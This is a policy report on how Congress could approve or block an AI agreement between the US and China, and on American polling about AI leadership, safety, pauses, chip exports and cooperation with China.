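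### When a limit on AI is a limit on weapons

An old statute, section 2573(b) of title 22 of the U.S. Code, could force a president to seek approval from Congress for mutual limits. It bars any action under "this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the action is taken through a treaty or authorised by a new law. The full clause is on FindLaw.

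A binding agreement to ban certain autonomous drones would clearly count as arms control. A cap on how much computing power a private company may use to train a model is harder to classify. The U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter defines arms control broadly, covering the inspection and limitation of "armaments of all kinds", but a chatbot is not obviously an armament. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would probably still count, because its limit on training would also apply to the Pentagon and so prevent the military from building a stronger model for cyberattacks or war planning.

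A president could get around the clause in at least two ways. A political understanding doesn't oblige the United States to do anything, so Trump could make the Shenzhen promise without a treaty. The clause limits action under an "Act", so a president's lawyers could also claim that it doesn't cover an agreement based only on the president's constitutional powers.

In 1972, Richard Nixon asked Congress to approve a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, and Congress did so by an ordinary joint resolution. When the agreement expired in 1977, Washington and Moscow each announced that they would keep respecting its limits, and Congress did not vote on the US announcement. A president who wanted to pause military AI could start with matching announcements like these with China, and a court challenge would be unlikely to succeed. But either country could end the pause with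 another announcement.

### The Iran review act as a model

Congress can also pass laws that give it time to examine a deal before it takes effect, which the Congressional Research Service calls "report-and-wait" laws. Some let a deal go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others require Congress to approve it.

In 2015 Republicans, and quite a few Democrats, wanted Congress to have a say over the nuclear deal that Barack Obama was negotiating with Iran. Obama threatened to veto their bill, but dropped the threat once it was clear that Congress would override him. The Senate passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1. Senator Tom Cotton cast the only vote against it because he wanted Obama to submit the deal as a treaty.

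The act required Obama to send Congress any agreement with Iran, including side documents, within five days, whether or not it was legally binding. Congress normally had 30 days to review an agreement, but it had 60 in this case because the text arrived during the summer. During the review, Obama could not lift the sanctions Congress had imposed. If Congress had enacted a resolution of disapproval, he could not have lifted them at all.

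In September 2015 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on such a resolution, two short of the 60 votes needed. The resolution died, and the deal went ahead although majorities in both chambers opposed it. Four Democrats voted with the Republicans, including Chuck Schumer, who became the Senate Democratic leader in January 2017. A president making a deal with a rival therefore can't assume that senior members of the president's own party will support it.

 

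Congress could pass a similar act for AI. It should work well against a deal that includes chips, because Congress could freeze the licences during the review, as it froze sanctions relief. It would work less well against a pause in which each country restrains its own companies, because China would receive nothing that Congress could withhold. The act would then have to withhold something else, such as the money for inspections. A review might also help a president. Obama had to reveal the whole text and defend it for two months, but he ended up with a deal that Congress had examined and failed to stop.

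### Counting the votes

Seventeen senators signed the September 2026 letter, 50 fewer than the 67 needed to approve a treaty if all senators vote. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need votes from both parties.

The seventeen signatures are a minimum count of the senators who publicly support talks. Republicans had partisan reasons not to sign a Democratic letter just before an election, and even Jim Banks, who approves of talks, didn't sign. Other senators would wait to see the text of an agreement. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26, with support from thirteen Republicans whom a count of signatures on a Democratic letter would have missed.

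The signers asked for negotiations and for Trump to consider a pause, so it would be just as wrong to forecast seventeen votes for a treaty. Some might reject a treaty that gave China chips or relied on weak inspections. Doubts about detecting cheating helped defeat the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it.

If a president signs an executive agreement and Congress passes a bill to forbid it, the president could veto the bill and keep the deal with the support of either 34 senators or 146 House members. The 17 senators who signed the letter are half the number needed in the Senate, and the 29 House Democrats who wrote to Rubio and Bessent are 117 short in the House.

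A president who doesn't want a deal can use the veto against its supporters. To pass a law over Trump's veto that funded a negotiating team or ordered a plan for an agreement, they would need 67 senators, 50 more than the 17, and 290 House members, 261 more than the 29. Even then, Trump could argue that Congress has no power to make him negotiate.

A president who wants an agreement with China therefore has a strong incentive not to make it a treaty. The main risk is that the agreement may not outlast the presidency. The table assumes that every member votes and that Congress hasn't passed a new rider or review act.

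| Offer | What the president can do alone | What needs a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks or an incident channel | Set them up by political understanding or executive agreement, and report them to Congress if the law requires it | Nothing, unless they need new money |
| Shared safety work | Agree to it and pay for it from existing budgets, within the limits of the Wolf Amendment | New money: 218 in the House and usually 60 in the Senate |
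| Mutual limits | Promise restraint in a political understanding | Binding rules for American companies: probably a new law, with 218 and usually 60. Binding limits on weapons: a new law or a treaty, which takes 67 senators |
| Technology sharing | Approve chips that the Commerce Department may license | The best chips, if the ban in the NDAA passes: a new law, with 218 and usually 60 |
| Joint control | Negotiate a draft | Probably a new law and money, with 218 and usually 60. Many senators would insist on a treaty, with 67 |

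## Polls on American leadership in AI and on China

Voters have no formal say over an executive agreement, but a president who expects them to hate a deal with China may never propose one. Pollsters have mostly asked Americans separately how much it matters that the United States leads in AI and what they think of China. Two respected research organisations seem to have got very different answers to the first question.

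### Pew and RAND on leading in AI

In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults from its own panel between 22 and 28 June.

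Among Republicans, 54 per cent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as part of it. The gap between age groups was wider, as 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over did so, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30.

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, had asked 2,000 adults a similar question in spring 2025, in a survey funded by its own income and donations. It asked them to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent gave a rating of 6 or more, including 37 per cent who gave a 10. Another 13 per cent chose 5, and 15 per cent chose a lower rating. RAND called this "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win in AI. It did not report results by party or exact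 survey dates.

Most of the disagreement comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew's 43 per cent leaves out everyone who said "somewhat important", while RAND's 72 per cent includes people who chose 6, one step above the middle of the scale. With the "somewhat" group added to Pew's total, 77 per cent of Americans think leading matters, slightly more than RAND's figure. If we instead count only the 9s and 10s in RAND's survey, its figure falls to 44 per cent, close to Pew's original result. There is no correct way to match a five-step scale to an eleven-step one, but either of these matches removes most of the gap.

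RAND's respondents were still more likely to choose the top answer. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 per cent chose "extremely important", compared with the 37 per cent who gave RAND a 10. The labels may explain part of this difference. Pew labelled all five answers, but RAND defined only the ends of its scale, with 0 meaning "unimportant" and 10 meaning "critical to U.S. national interest". People who feel strongly may choose 10 if they haven't been told what an 8 means. RAND also asked about the "development and use" of AI, while Pew asked only about developing it. Someone who doesn't care whether the best model is American might still want American hospitals to be the best at using AI.

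The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the United States or China was ahead immediately before it asked how important leading was. Thinking about China may have made leadership seem more urgent, in which case Pew's figure would have been even lower without the earlier question. Or it may have made some people feel that the race was already lost.

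The samples probably matter less. Both organisations aimed to represent all American adults, and their samples were large enough that chance alone would rarely move either figure by more than about three points. In both surveys, men, older people and more educated people cared more about the US leading in AI, so the two questions seem to measure much the same attitude.

Opinion may also have changed in the year or so between the surveys, because Americans have become more wary of AI. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that 39 per cent thought AI's benefits were not worth the risks in July 2026, up from 27 per cent in 2025. People who like AI less may care less about whether the United States leads in it. To separate this change from the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different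 one of the two questions.

RAND also concluded that Americans think winning the AI race "should be a top national priority", which is a stronger claim than its data support. It did not ask people to rank AI against jobs or health care. The paper's title says that a majority see leadership as crucial, but only 37 per cent chose the answer labelled "critical".

### What being behind might do

More Americans think China leads in developing AI than think the United States does. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36 per cent said China was more advanced and 12 per cent said the United States was. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure. Democrats chose China over the United States by 43 per cent to 9, and Republicans did so by 30 to 17.

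The belief is common in other countries too. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research company Public First, in which most saw China leading on AI capability. However, American systems still had a small lead in the performance figures that Abiri cites.

The belief that China is winning could raise or lower public support for an offer to Beijing, depending on what the offer contains. Americans who hold this belief might welcome a mutual pause because it would stop China from pulling further ahead, or reject it because it would leave the United States in second place. Shared safety work would look more worthwhile to them if Chinese researchers have something to teach, while selling China advanced chips would look worse because it would help the country they think is ahead. The belief should make little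 difference to support for an incident channel, because Americans would want to hear about a dangerous accident in a Chinese laboratory whoever was ahead.

There is a little evidence from China. Michigan Public (2025) reported on a survey in which Chinese people who saw the United States as the stronger economy were more likely to favour friendly cooperation with it, while those who thought China was stronger were more likely to want to limit American power. American Democrats show a similar pattern, as they are more likely than Republicans both to think China is ahead in AI and to favour cooperation. But the parties disagree about so much else that their views on cooperation may have nothing to do with which country they think is ahead.

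RAND also asked people how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38 per cent gave the maximum answer of 10. Even so, Americans' views of China improved as people came to think it was ahead.

### From enemy to rival

Pew has asked about China every year, and the table gives its figures from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). The 2026 figures for favourable views come from a March survey of 3,507 adults, and those for "enemy" come from a January survey of 8,512 adults. People who were asked whether China is an enemy could also call it a competitor or a partner.

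| Share of each group | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults who view China favourably | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| Republicans who do | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Democrats who do | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| All adults who call China an enemy | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Republicans who do | 59% | 45% | 44% |
| Democrats who do | 28% | 22% | 14% |

In March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans still viewed China unfavourably. Gallup found similar views in 2024, when 20 per cent saw it favourably. But most Americans now call China a competitor, and the share who call it an enemy has fallen by a third in two years. Among Republicans, nearly all of that fall came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, while among Democrats the share kept falling after the 2025 survey.

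The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled on foreign policy for about fifty years, offered people different labels for China in a survey with the broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos questioned 1,025 adults on 13–15 March 2026. In results published in May, before Trump went to Beijing, 37 per cent called China a rival, 21 per cent an adversary, 18 per cent a necessary partner and 2 per cent an ally. The other 21 per cent did not know. Thirty-two per cent of Republicans chose "adversary", compared with 10 per cent of Democrats, according to the Council's *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026).

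The same poll found plenty of support for trade with China. Seventy-two per cent of respondents, including 70 per cent of Republicans, would back lower tariffs on Chinese imports if China bought more American farm goods in return. Support for raising those tariffs had dropped from 55 per cent in autumn 2024 to 38 per cent. But 69 per cent, including 87 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats, wanted to ban American companies from selling China sensitive high-tech products. The question did not name AI chips, but a president who offered them to Xi would probably be going against public opinion. Lower tariffs would be a much more popular offer in return for limits on AI.

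The Council's main annual survey asks whether the United States should pursue "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China or actively limit the growth of its power. In July 2026, 57 per cent chose cooperation, up from 40 per cent in 2024, and 40 per cent chose limiting China (Kafura 2026, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*). Republicans are split. About three-fifths of them support Trump's MAGA movement, and 63 per cent of that group wanted to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Trump's offers to Xi are therefore at odds with the views of most of his MAGA supporters.

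Part of the shift may be a reaction to Trump. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025), Kafura suggested that Democrats who had accepted Biden's version of competition disliked Trump's, and that higher prices from tariffs had turned people against confrontation. If he is right, some of the new support for cooperation has little to do with China and might fade after Trump leaves office.

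Third Way, a centre-left think tank, found even more support for cooperation when it polled 1,000 registered voters with the firm Impact Research from 1 to 7 May 2026. Sagatelova and Guha (2026), in *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, reported that 69 per cent, with agreement across party lines, wanted the government to work with China where interests align "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". They wrote that this was more than double the share who had said "something similar" three years earlier.

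The wording accounts for some of that rise. In 2023, 32 per cent of respondents thought the country should seek economic cooperation or consensus with China, according to Third Way's *Shifting into High Gear* (2025). Seeking cooperation or consensus is more demanding than working together where interests already align, and few people would support stopping China "at every turn". The direction of the change is more believable than its size, because other polls show a shift the same way. The share of voters calling China an enemy in Third Way's polling fell from 36 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2025, and YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations* reports that the share wanting a more distant relationship fell from 33 per cent to 15 per cent in three years.

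Third Way also asked voters what worried them most about the relationship with China, and the top answers were cyberattacks and economic dependence. In its focus groups, people talked about power grids and banks going down. An agreement on AI-enabled hacking would directly address the fear of cyberattacks, so it may be easier to explain to voters than a limit on training AI models.

### Why people can want both

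Neither Pew nor RAND asked whether people would give up anything to lead in AI, so the same person could call leadership very important and say the same about safety or peace. Polls that make people choose between these goals measure which ones they put first.

Many people want the United States to keep its edge in technology and also to cooperate with China, according to the 2025 Chicago Council survey of 2,148 adults. Keeping that edge was a very important goal for 58 per cent, and 53 per cent preferred friendly cooperation with China. These shares add up to 111 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 11 per cent held both views. Among Democrats the figures were 57 and 66 per cent, so the overlap was at least 23 per cent. The real overlap is probably much larger than these minimums.

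Many Americans would rather both cooperate with China and limit it than choose one. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low* (2024), a majority of Republicans wanted to limit China's power. But when the Council added the option of cooperating when appropriate and limiting China when appropriate, 52 per cent of Republicans and 55 per cent of all Americans chose it. That is close to the position of the senators who want both chip controls and talks.

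People may also want the US to lead in AI for reasons that have little to do with China. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND attributes this to the opportunities they see in the technology. Someone who wants American companies to profit from AI has no obvious reason to oppose an incident channel, though they might oppose a pause in development.

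A newer survey by the Washington think tank Brookings and the Chicago Council suggests where the parties would disagree. It ran from 25 September to 5 October 2026, just after Xi's visit. Both parties thought it very important to avoid a military conflict, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026). Most Democrats also thought it very important to cooperate on shared problems such as climate change and arms control, while Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China. A president could therefore present an AI agreement to both parties as a way to avoid war, but would lose many Republicans' support if it seemed to let China catch up.

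### How firmly people hold these views

A third of Pew's respondents said they were not sure who was ahead in AI. Pew did not offer "not sure" as an answer to the next question, on the importance of leading. Almost nobody skipped that question, so nearly all of the unsure respondents gave a rating. Some of them may have picked "somewhat important" because it was the closest option to having no opinion.

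Other polls also suggest that many Americans have not thought much about the subject. El Baz and Bach found that 40 per cent felt they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks against its benefits. Montanaro (2026) reported in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* that only 42 per cent were following news about US-China relations even somewhat closely, compared with 70 per cent for the economy. These people could change their minds quickly if a politician they trust attacked or defended a deal.

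However, people who don't know which country has the better models may still firmly oppose sharing American ones. Opinion on rules for AI also seems to be settling. The share who said they didn't know enough to judge how much regulation there should be fell from 37 per cent in 2025 to 16 per cent in July 2026, when 52 per cent said there was too little. That was the most common answer even among Republicans, at 45 per cent.

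## Polls that make people choose between speed, safety and agreement with China

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in AI in return for safety rules. That includes most Republicans in nearly every poll that gives results by party. But no pollster appears to have asked whether people would support an agreement on AI with China, or a pause that bound both countries. The senators who asked Trump in September 2026 for talks on such measures could cite many polls showing that voters favour caution, but hardly any on whether voters want the US to negotiate it with Xi.

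For most of the five kinds of offer, a president therefore has to guess public opinion from poll questions about something similar. This is risky because small changes in wording can greatly change the answers.

### Safety or speed

Gallup asked adults to choose between safety rules and speed in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States competitive in AI. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent chose safety rules. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 per cent held both views. The sponsor makes the result more believable, since an organisation worried about losing to China has no obvious interest in finding that Americans want to go slower.

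Other pollsters have found similar majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. Two weeks earlier, *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that names no sponsor, simply asked people whether they prioritised safety or innovation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll of registered voters. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI, ran the oldest of these polls in late June 2024, and TIME published the results.

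| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall's Gallup survey | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9%. Democrats 88% cautious, Republicans 79% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |
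| *Trump and AI* | Safety | Innovation | 76% to 12%. Democrats 80% to 10%, Republicans 73% to 18% |
| Balara's Fox News poll | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the United States | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| TIME's 2024 poll | Take a careful, controlled approach | Go as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% cautious in each party |

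Five pollsters with different sponsors and wordings are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction of public opinion. The size of the majorities is less reliable, because the cautious answer was usually easy to give. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which made caution sound like leaving things as they are. It also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried only about companies leaking medical records would have picked the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

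In its 2024 question, the AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That description could appeal to China hawks, so some of the 75 per cent of Republicans who chose this approach may have done so because they oppose China rather than because they favour caution.

### When the price is falling behind

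Americans are less sure about caution when it might mean losing their lead in AI. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk, according to Goddard's summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026). Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over China and other countries.

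In the same month, Quinnipiac found that only 9 per cent of respondents opposed safety standards that would slow AI down. Slower development only delays better AI, while falling behind lets another country get it first. The proposals in the two polls also differed, and independent standards sound milder than a slowdown, so the fear of losing the lead probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Change Research, a polling company, got a more cautious answer to a similar question. In its survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might cede the lead in AI to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) gives no percentages, so the size of the majority is unclear. For Republicans, it reports only that more wanted regulation than opposed it.

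In March 2025, Change Research had asked 2,299 voters about a vaguer drawback, that stricter rules might make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party still chose the rules. Mentioning China may therefore have reduced Republican support for the cautious option, though Swartz's summary has too little detail to show by how much.

The 2025 survey also found majority support, again in every party, for slowing down China's AI. A mutual limit would do that and American rules would not, so some voters might prefer a deal with China to the domestic rules they have already said they would accept.

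An older poll gives a rough idea of how much a warning about China can change people's views. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that support for fast development rose by 14 points to 33 per cent after a message about the Chinese threat. Even after the message, 50 per cent wanted limits on AI.

The Human Artistry Campaign's poll of March 2026 is weaker evidence. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The campaign is a coalition of creative organisations whose members could lose work to AI, and it called the issue "vote-moving" in its report. The poll compared the popularity of separate statements, so it doesn't show which people would choose if they could have only one.

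An independent poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found the same order, though. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said this about competing with China. This poll also let people call everything important. Human control clearly worries more Americans than China does, but the result doesn't show that they would accept China winning.

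### How the alternative changes the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The same policy appeared in more than one pair, so the results show how its support changed with the alternative. One such policy was a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21 (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

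Support for the ban was 42 points lower when people had a moderate alternative, so a campaigner could accurately quote 63 per cent and an AI company 21 per cent. The institute interprets this as a rejection of an unregulated industry more than a call for a ban, which seems right.

An agreement with China would face the same problem. Its supporters would want voters to compare it with an uncontrolled race, while its opponents would say that America could have strict safety rules at home and keep its chips from China without trusting Xi. On these figures, supporters could find the second comparison much harder to win.

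The survey also shows why agree-or-disagree questions make almost any safety proposal look more popular than it is. People tend to agree with a statement that sounds reasonable, especially on a subject they haven't thought about. The institute found that 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 per cent agreed with a single statement that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should deal with it.

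Majorities were smaller when the questions offered a more plausible alternative. Respondents preferred required government review of the strongest models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24. Sixty-one per cent of Republicans and 67 per cent of Democrats chose government-led standards. These are probably better estimates of how many voters want binding rules, although they come from an organisation that wants such rules too.

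### Talks and joint safety work

There seems to be no published poll on the AI incident channel, the main subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), or on the SI Dialogue. People who fear that AI could escape human control have an obvious reason to want a warning about a dangerous accident in China. But they may not expect much from talks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March and found that only 5 per cent thought AI would have a positive effect on US-China relations.

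Pollsters' questions about working with other countries on AI have mostly been about friendly countries. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 55 per cent supported coordinating safety standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it. Democrats supported it by a slightly larger margin than Republicans, 49 per cent of whom were in favour. In Gallup's survey, 42 per cent wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a few close allies and 14 per cent alone. Among Republicans, only 19 per cent wanted the United States to work alone.

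None of this measures support for working with Beijing. The closest question about China comes from YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens on 18–22 May. It asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies and, separately, whether they should share medical research.

| Should American companies share this with Chinese companies? | All | Democrats | Republicans |
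|---|---|---|---|
| AI research: should | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| AI research: should not | 53% | 49% | 64% |
| Medical research: should | 39% | 55% | 27% |
| Medical research: should not | 31% | 24% | 43% |

Most Democrats would share medical research with China but few would share AI research, so they don't oppose all scientific cooperation with the country. Many probably think medical research helps everyone, while AI research helps whoever has it. They could see joint work on AI safety either way. An administration would want to present it as more like medicine, for instance as a shared method for stopping AI from helping terrorists make a virus. Critics would call it giving AI secrets to China, and more people would accept that description at first.

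The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would also be between governments rather than companies. More than a third of YouGov's respondents were unsure about sharing AI research, which leaves more room for persuasion than the 10 per cent suggests.

### Pausing alone or with China

Many Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to pause or slow down. In a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025, 67 per cent supported a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 per cent opposed it, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

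Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts have proposed" the pause. It gave no argument against a pause and did not mention that other experts disagree. Someone with no opinion on AI could reasonably have deferred to the experts.

More recent questions with several options suggest that Americans prefer slowing down to stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A president would be closer to public opinion in offering Xi a mutual slowdown than a full pause.

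But these questions leave out what China would do. Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in the United States, and Verasight did not specify who would pause. Respondents may have imagined the whole world stopping or only American companies stopping, or they may not have thought about it.

Consider two questions that a pollster could ask:

- Should American companies stop training more powerful AI, even if Chinese companies carry on?
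- Should the United States and China both stop, with inspectors from each country checking the other's data centres?

Verification could raise or lower support for a pause agreed with China. If the checks worked, the United States would not fall behind, so the people in the Politico poll who were unwilling to lose the lead might accept the pause. But some people who would happily restrain American AI companies would dislike letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and mentioning inspectors could remind people that China might cheat. A question about a verified pause might therefore get less support than a vaguer one about "working with China to slow AI down", even though the verified pause would be safer for the United States.

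For the same reason, Change Research's majority for stricter rules doesn't show that voters would back a deal. People who accept American rules at the risk of losing the lead trust their own government to write and enforce them. A deal would also require them to trust Beijing, or at least the inspectors. The poll can't show whether they would accept that in return for Chinese restraint.

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll asked about something a little closer to mutual limits. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23 per cent preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and get a decisive advantage over China. The limits in that question would apply to every country, but the United States would use its advantage to impose them. Scher and colleagues' draft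 agreement would have the two countries govern the limits together, which is a very different thing to ask Americans to accept.

### Treaties and international bodies

The best available evidence on public support for a verified mutual limit comes from a question about weapons. In 2025 the University of Maryland asked Americans about a treaty to ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first evaluated arguments for and against, including the warning that a ban could give the upper hand to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Seventy-four per cent favoured the treaty, including 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats.

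This method makes people consider an objection before they decide, so they are less likely to agree with whatever they hear first. The objection is very similar to the one Banks makes about an AI deal, and most Republicans still wanted the treaty after hearing it.

But the result doesn't easily apply to a pause in training AI models. Machines that choose whom to kill are frightening and bring most people no benefit, whereas many people use chatbots every day. A treaty open to all countries may also sound better than a bargain with China. Real voters would hear the arguments from politicians they like or dislike, not in a balanced list. Support had already fallen from 81 per cent in 2024. The survey is directly relevant to the Shenzhen understanding about military AI, and suggests that a stronger, enforceable version would be popular in both parties.

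It is also the closest thing to a poll on joint control, because the agency would have power over the United States. But the agency would enforce a ban, rather than build advanced AI as a joint laboratory would. Nobody appears to have asked Americans about a laboratory run with China, or about an institution in which only Washington and Beijing had a vote. Given the answers on sharing AI research, a laboratory that gave Chinese scientists access to the best American models would probably be very unpopular at first.

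### Chips and models

Technology sharing is the only kind of offer that pollsters have asked Americans about directly and repeatedly, and most oppose it. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 people on 1–5 May. Fifty-eight per cent would ban the sale of any AI chips to China, 33 per cent would allow sales of only the less advanced ones, and 9 per cent would allow sales of the best. Half of Democrats and 67 per cent of Republicans supported the full ban.

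The question gave arguments for both sides but slightly favoured a ban. People first heard that selling chips would make American companies the leaders in the Chinese market. The case for a ban came next and included a rebuttal, that China would never let an American company control that market, while the case for selling didn't rebut any argument for a ban. If the question had been fairer, fewer people might have supported a full ban, though probably not many more would have chosen to sell the best chips, which only 9 per cent did.

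Trump's current policy, which lets China buy the H200 but nothing better, is close to the middle option. Only 29 per cent of Republicans chose that option, so the ban in the NDAA, if it becomes law, will still be more permissive than most Republican voters say they want. Younger people were more open to sales, and 49 per cent of Generation Z chose the middle option, but American Compass interviewed only 122 of them.

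The AI Policy Institute polled voters on the chip bills themselves. Sixty-six per cent supported the AI Overwatch Act and 13 per cent opposed it, according to the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. Support was 72 per cent among Republicans and 63 per cent among Democrats. The institute described the bill as strengthening congressional oversight of exports to "countries of concern". Few people will defend weaker oversight of such exports, so the American Compass question, though flawed, is a better measure.

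There is less polling on sharing AI models than on chips. In the institute's 2024 poll, 63 per cent thought it should be illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 per cent disagreed. Support for a ban was 73 per cent among Republicans and 59 per cent among Democrats. None of these polls included a question on whether people would accept sales of chips or models in return for a Chinese promise to limit AI, which is the most likely form of a US offer to cooperate.

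### Caution without trust in Beijing

Majorities in both parties still favor caution when the pollster has no stake in the result, and when people have to choose between two policies. Those majorities are less certain when caution might put China ahead, especially among Trump's voters. Americans' desire for safer AI has not led them to trust China.

On 20–23 November 2026, just after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, 28 per cent of Americans called China an enemy and 32 per cent unfriendly, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*. Only 17 per cent called it friendly and 4 per cent an ally. The two hostile answers totalled 60 per cent, up from 54 per cent in YouGov's May survey, so two more summits and an AI dialogue don't seem to have improved Americans' view of China. YouGov did not offer "competitor" as an answer, which most people choose when Pew offers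 it.

America's New Majority Project asked more directly about compliance in its older poll and found that just 4 per cent greatly trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits. American Compass found that 70 per cent, including 64 per cent of Democrats, thought the party controlled China's private companies and its military. That belief is a good reason to oppose selling chips to a Chinese company, but it should also reassure people slightly about a mutual limit, because a government with that much control could make its companies obey.

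Americans want deals with China even though they distrust it. Before Trump went to Beijing in May, 66 per cent told American Compass that he should seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, and 12 per cent wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further. American Compass classed 39 per cent of its respondents as strong hawks, meaning they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and full Chinese access to American chips. Even they preferred a deal, by 55 per cent to 24. However, an economic deal is easier to check than one on AI, because Americans can count soybean shipments more easily than they can yet tell whether a Chinese laboratory has stopped training a model.

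## Experiments on race messages and on who proposes an agreement

Recent pollsters have not asked Americans about an AI agreement with China, but in June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included a similar question in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They ran the survey for the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, and published the results in 2019. On average people weakly agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race. They also weakly agreed that it should invest more in military AI to keep up with China.

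GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* included a drawback in each statement. People had to consider investing "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race", and cooperating even if the United States gave up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation were common safety standards and joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, so the question covered shared safety work and perhaps a mild form of mutual limits.

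The correlation between the two answers was -0.05, so people's views on military AI barely predicted their views on cooperation. Of those who wanted to cooperate, 29 per cent also wanted to invest more, a bit like the senators who want both talks and chip controls.

### A warning about war

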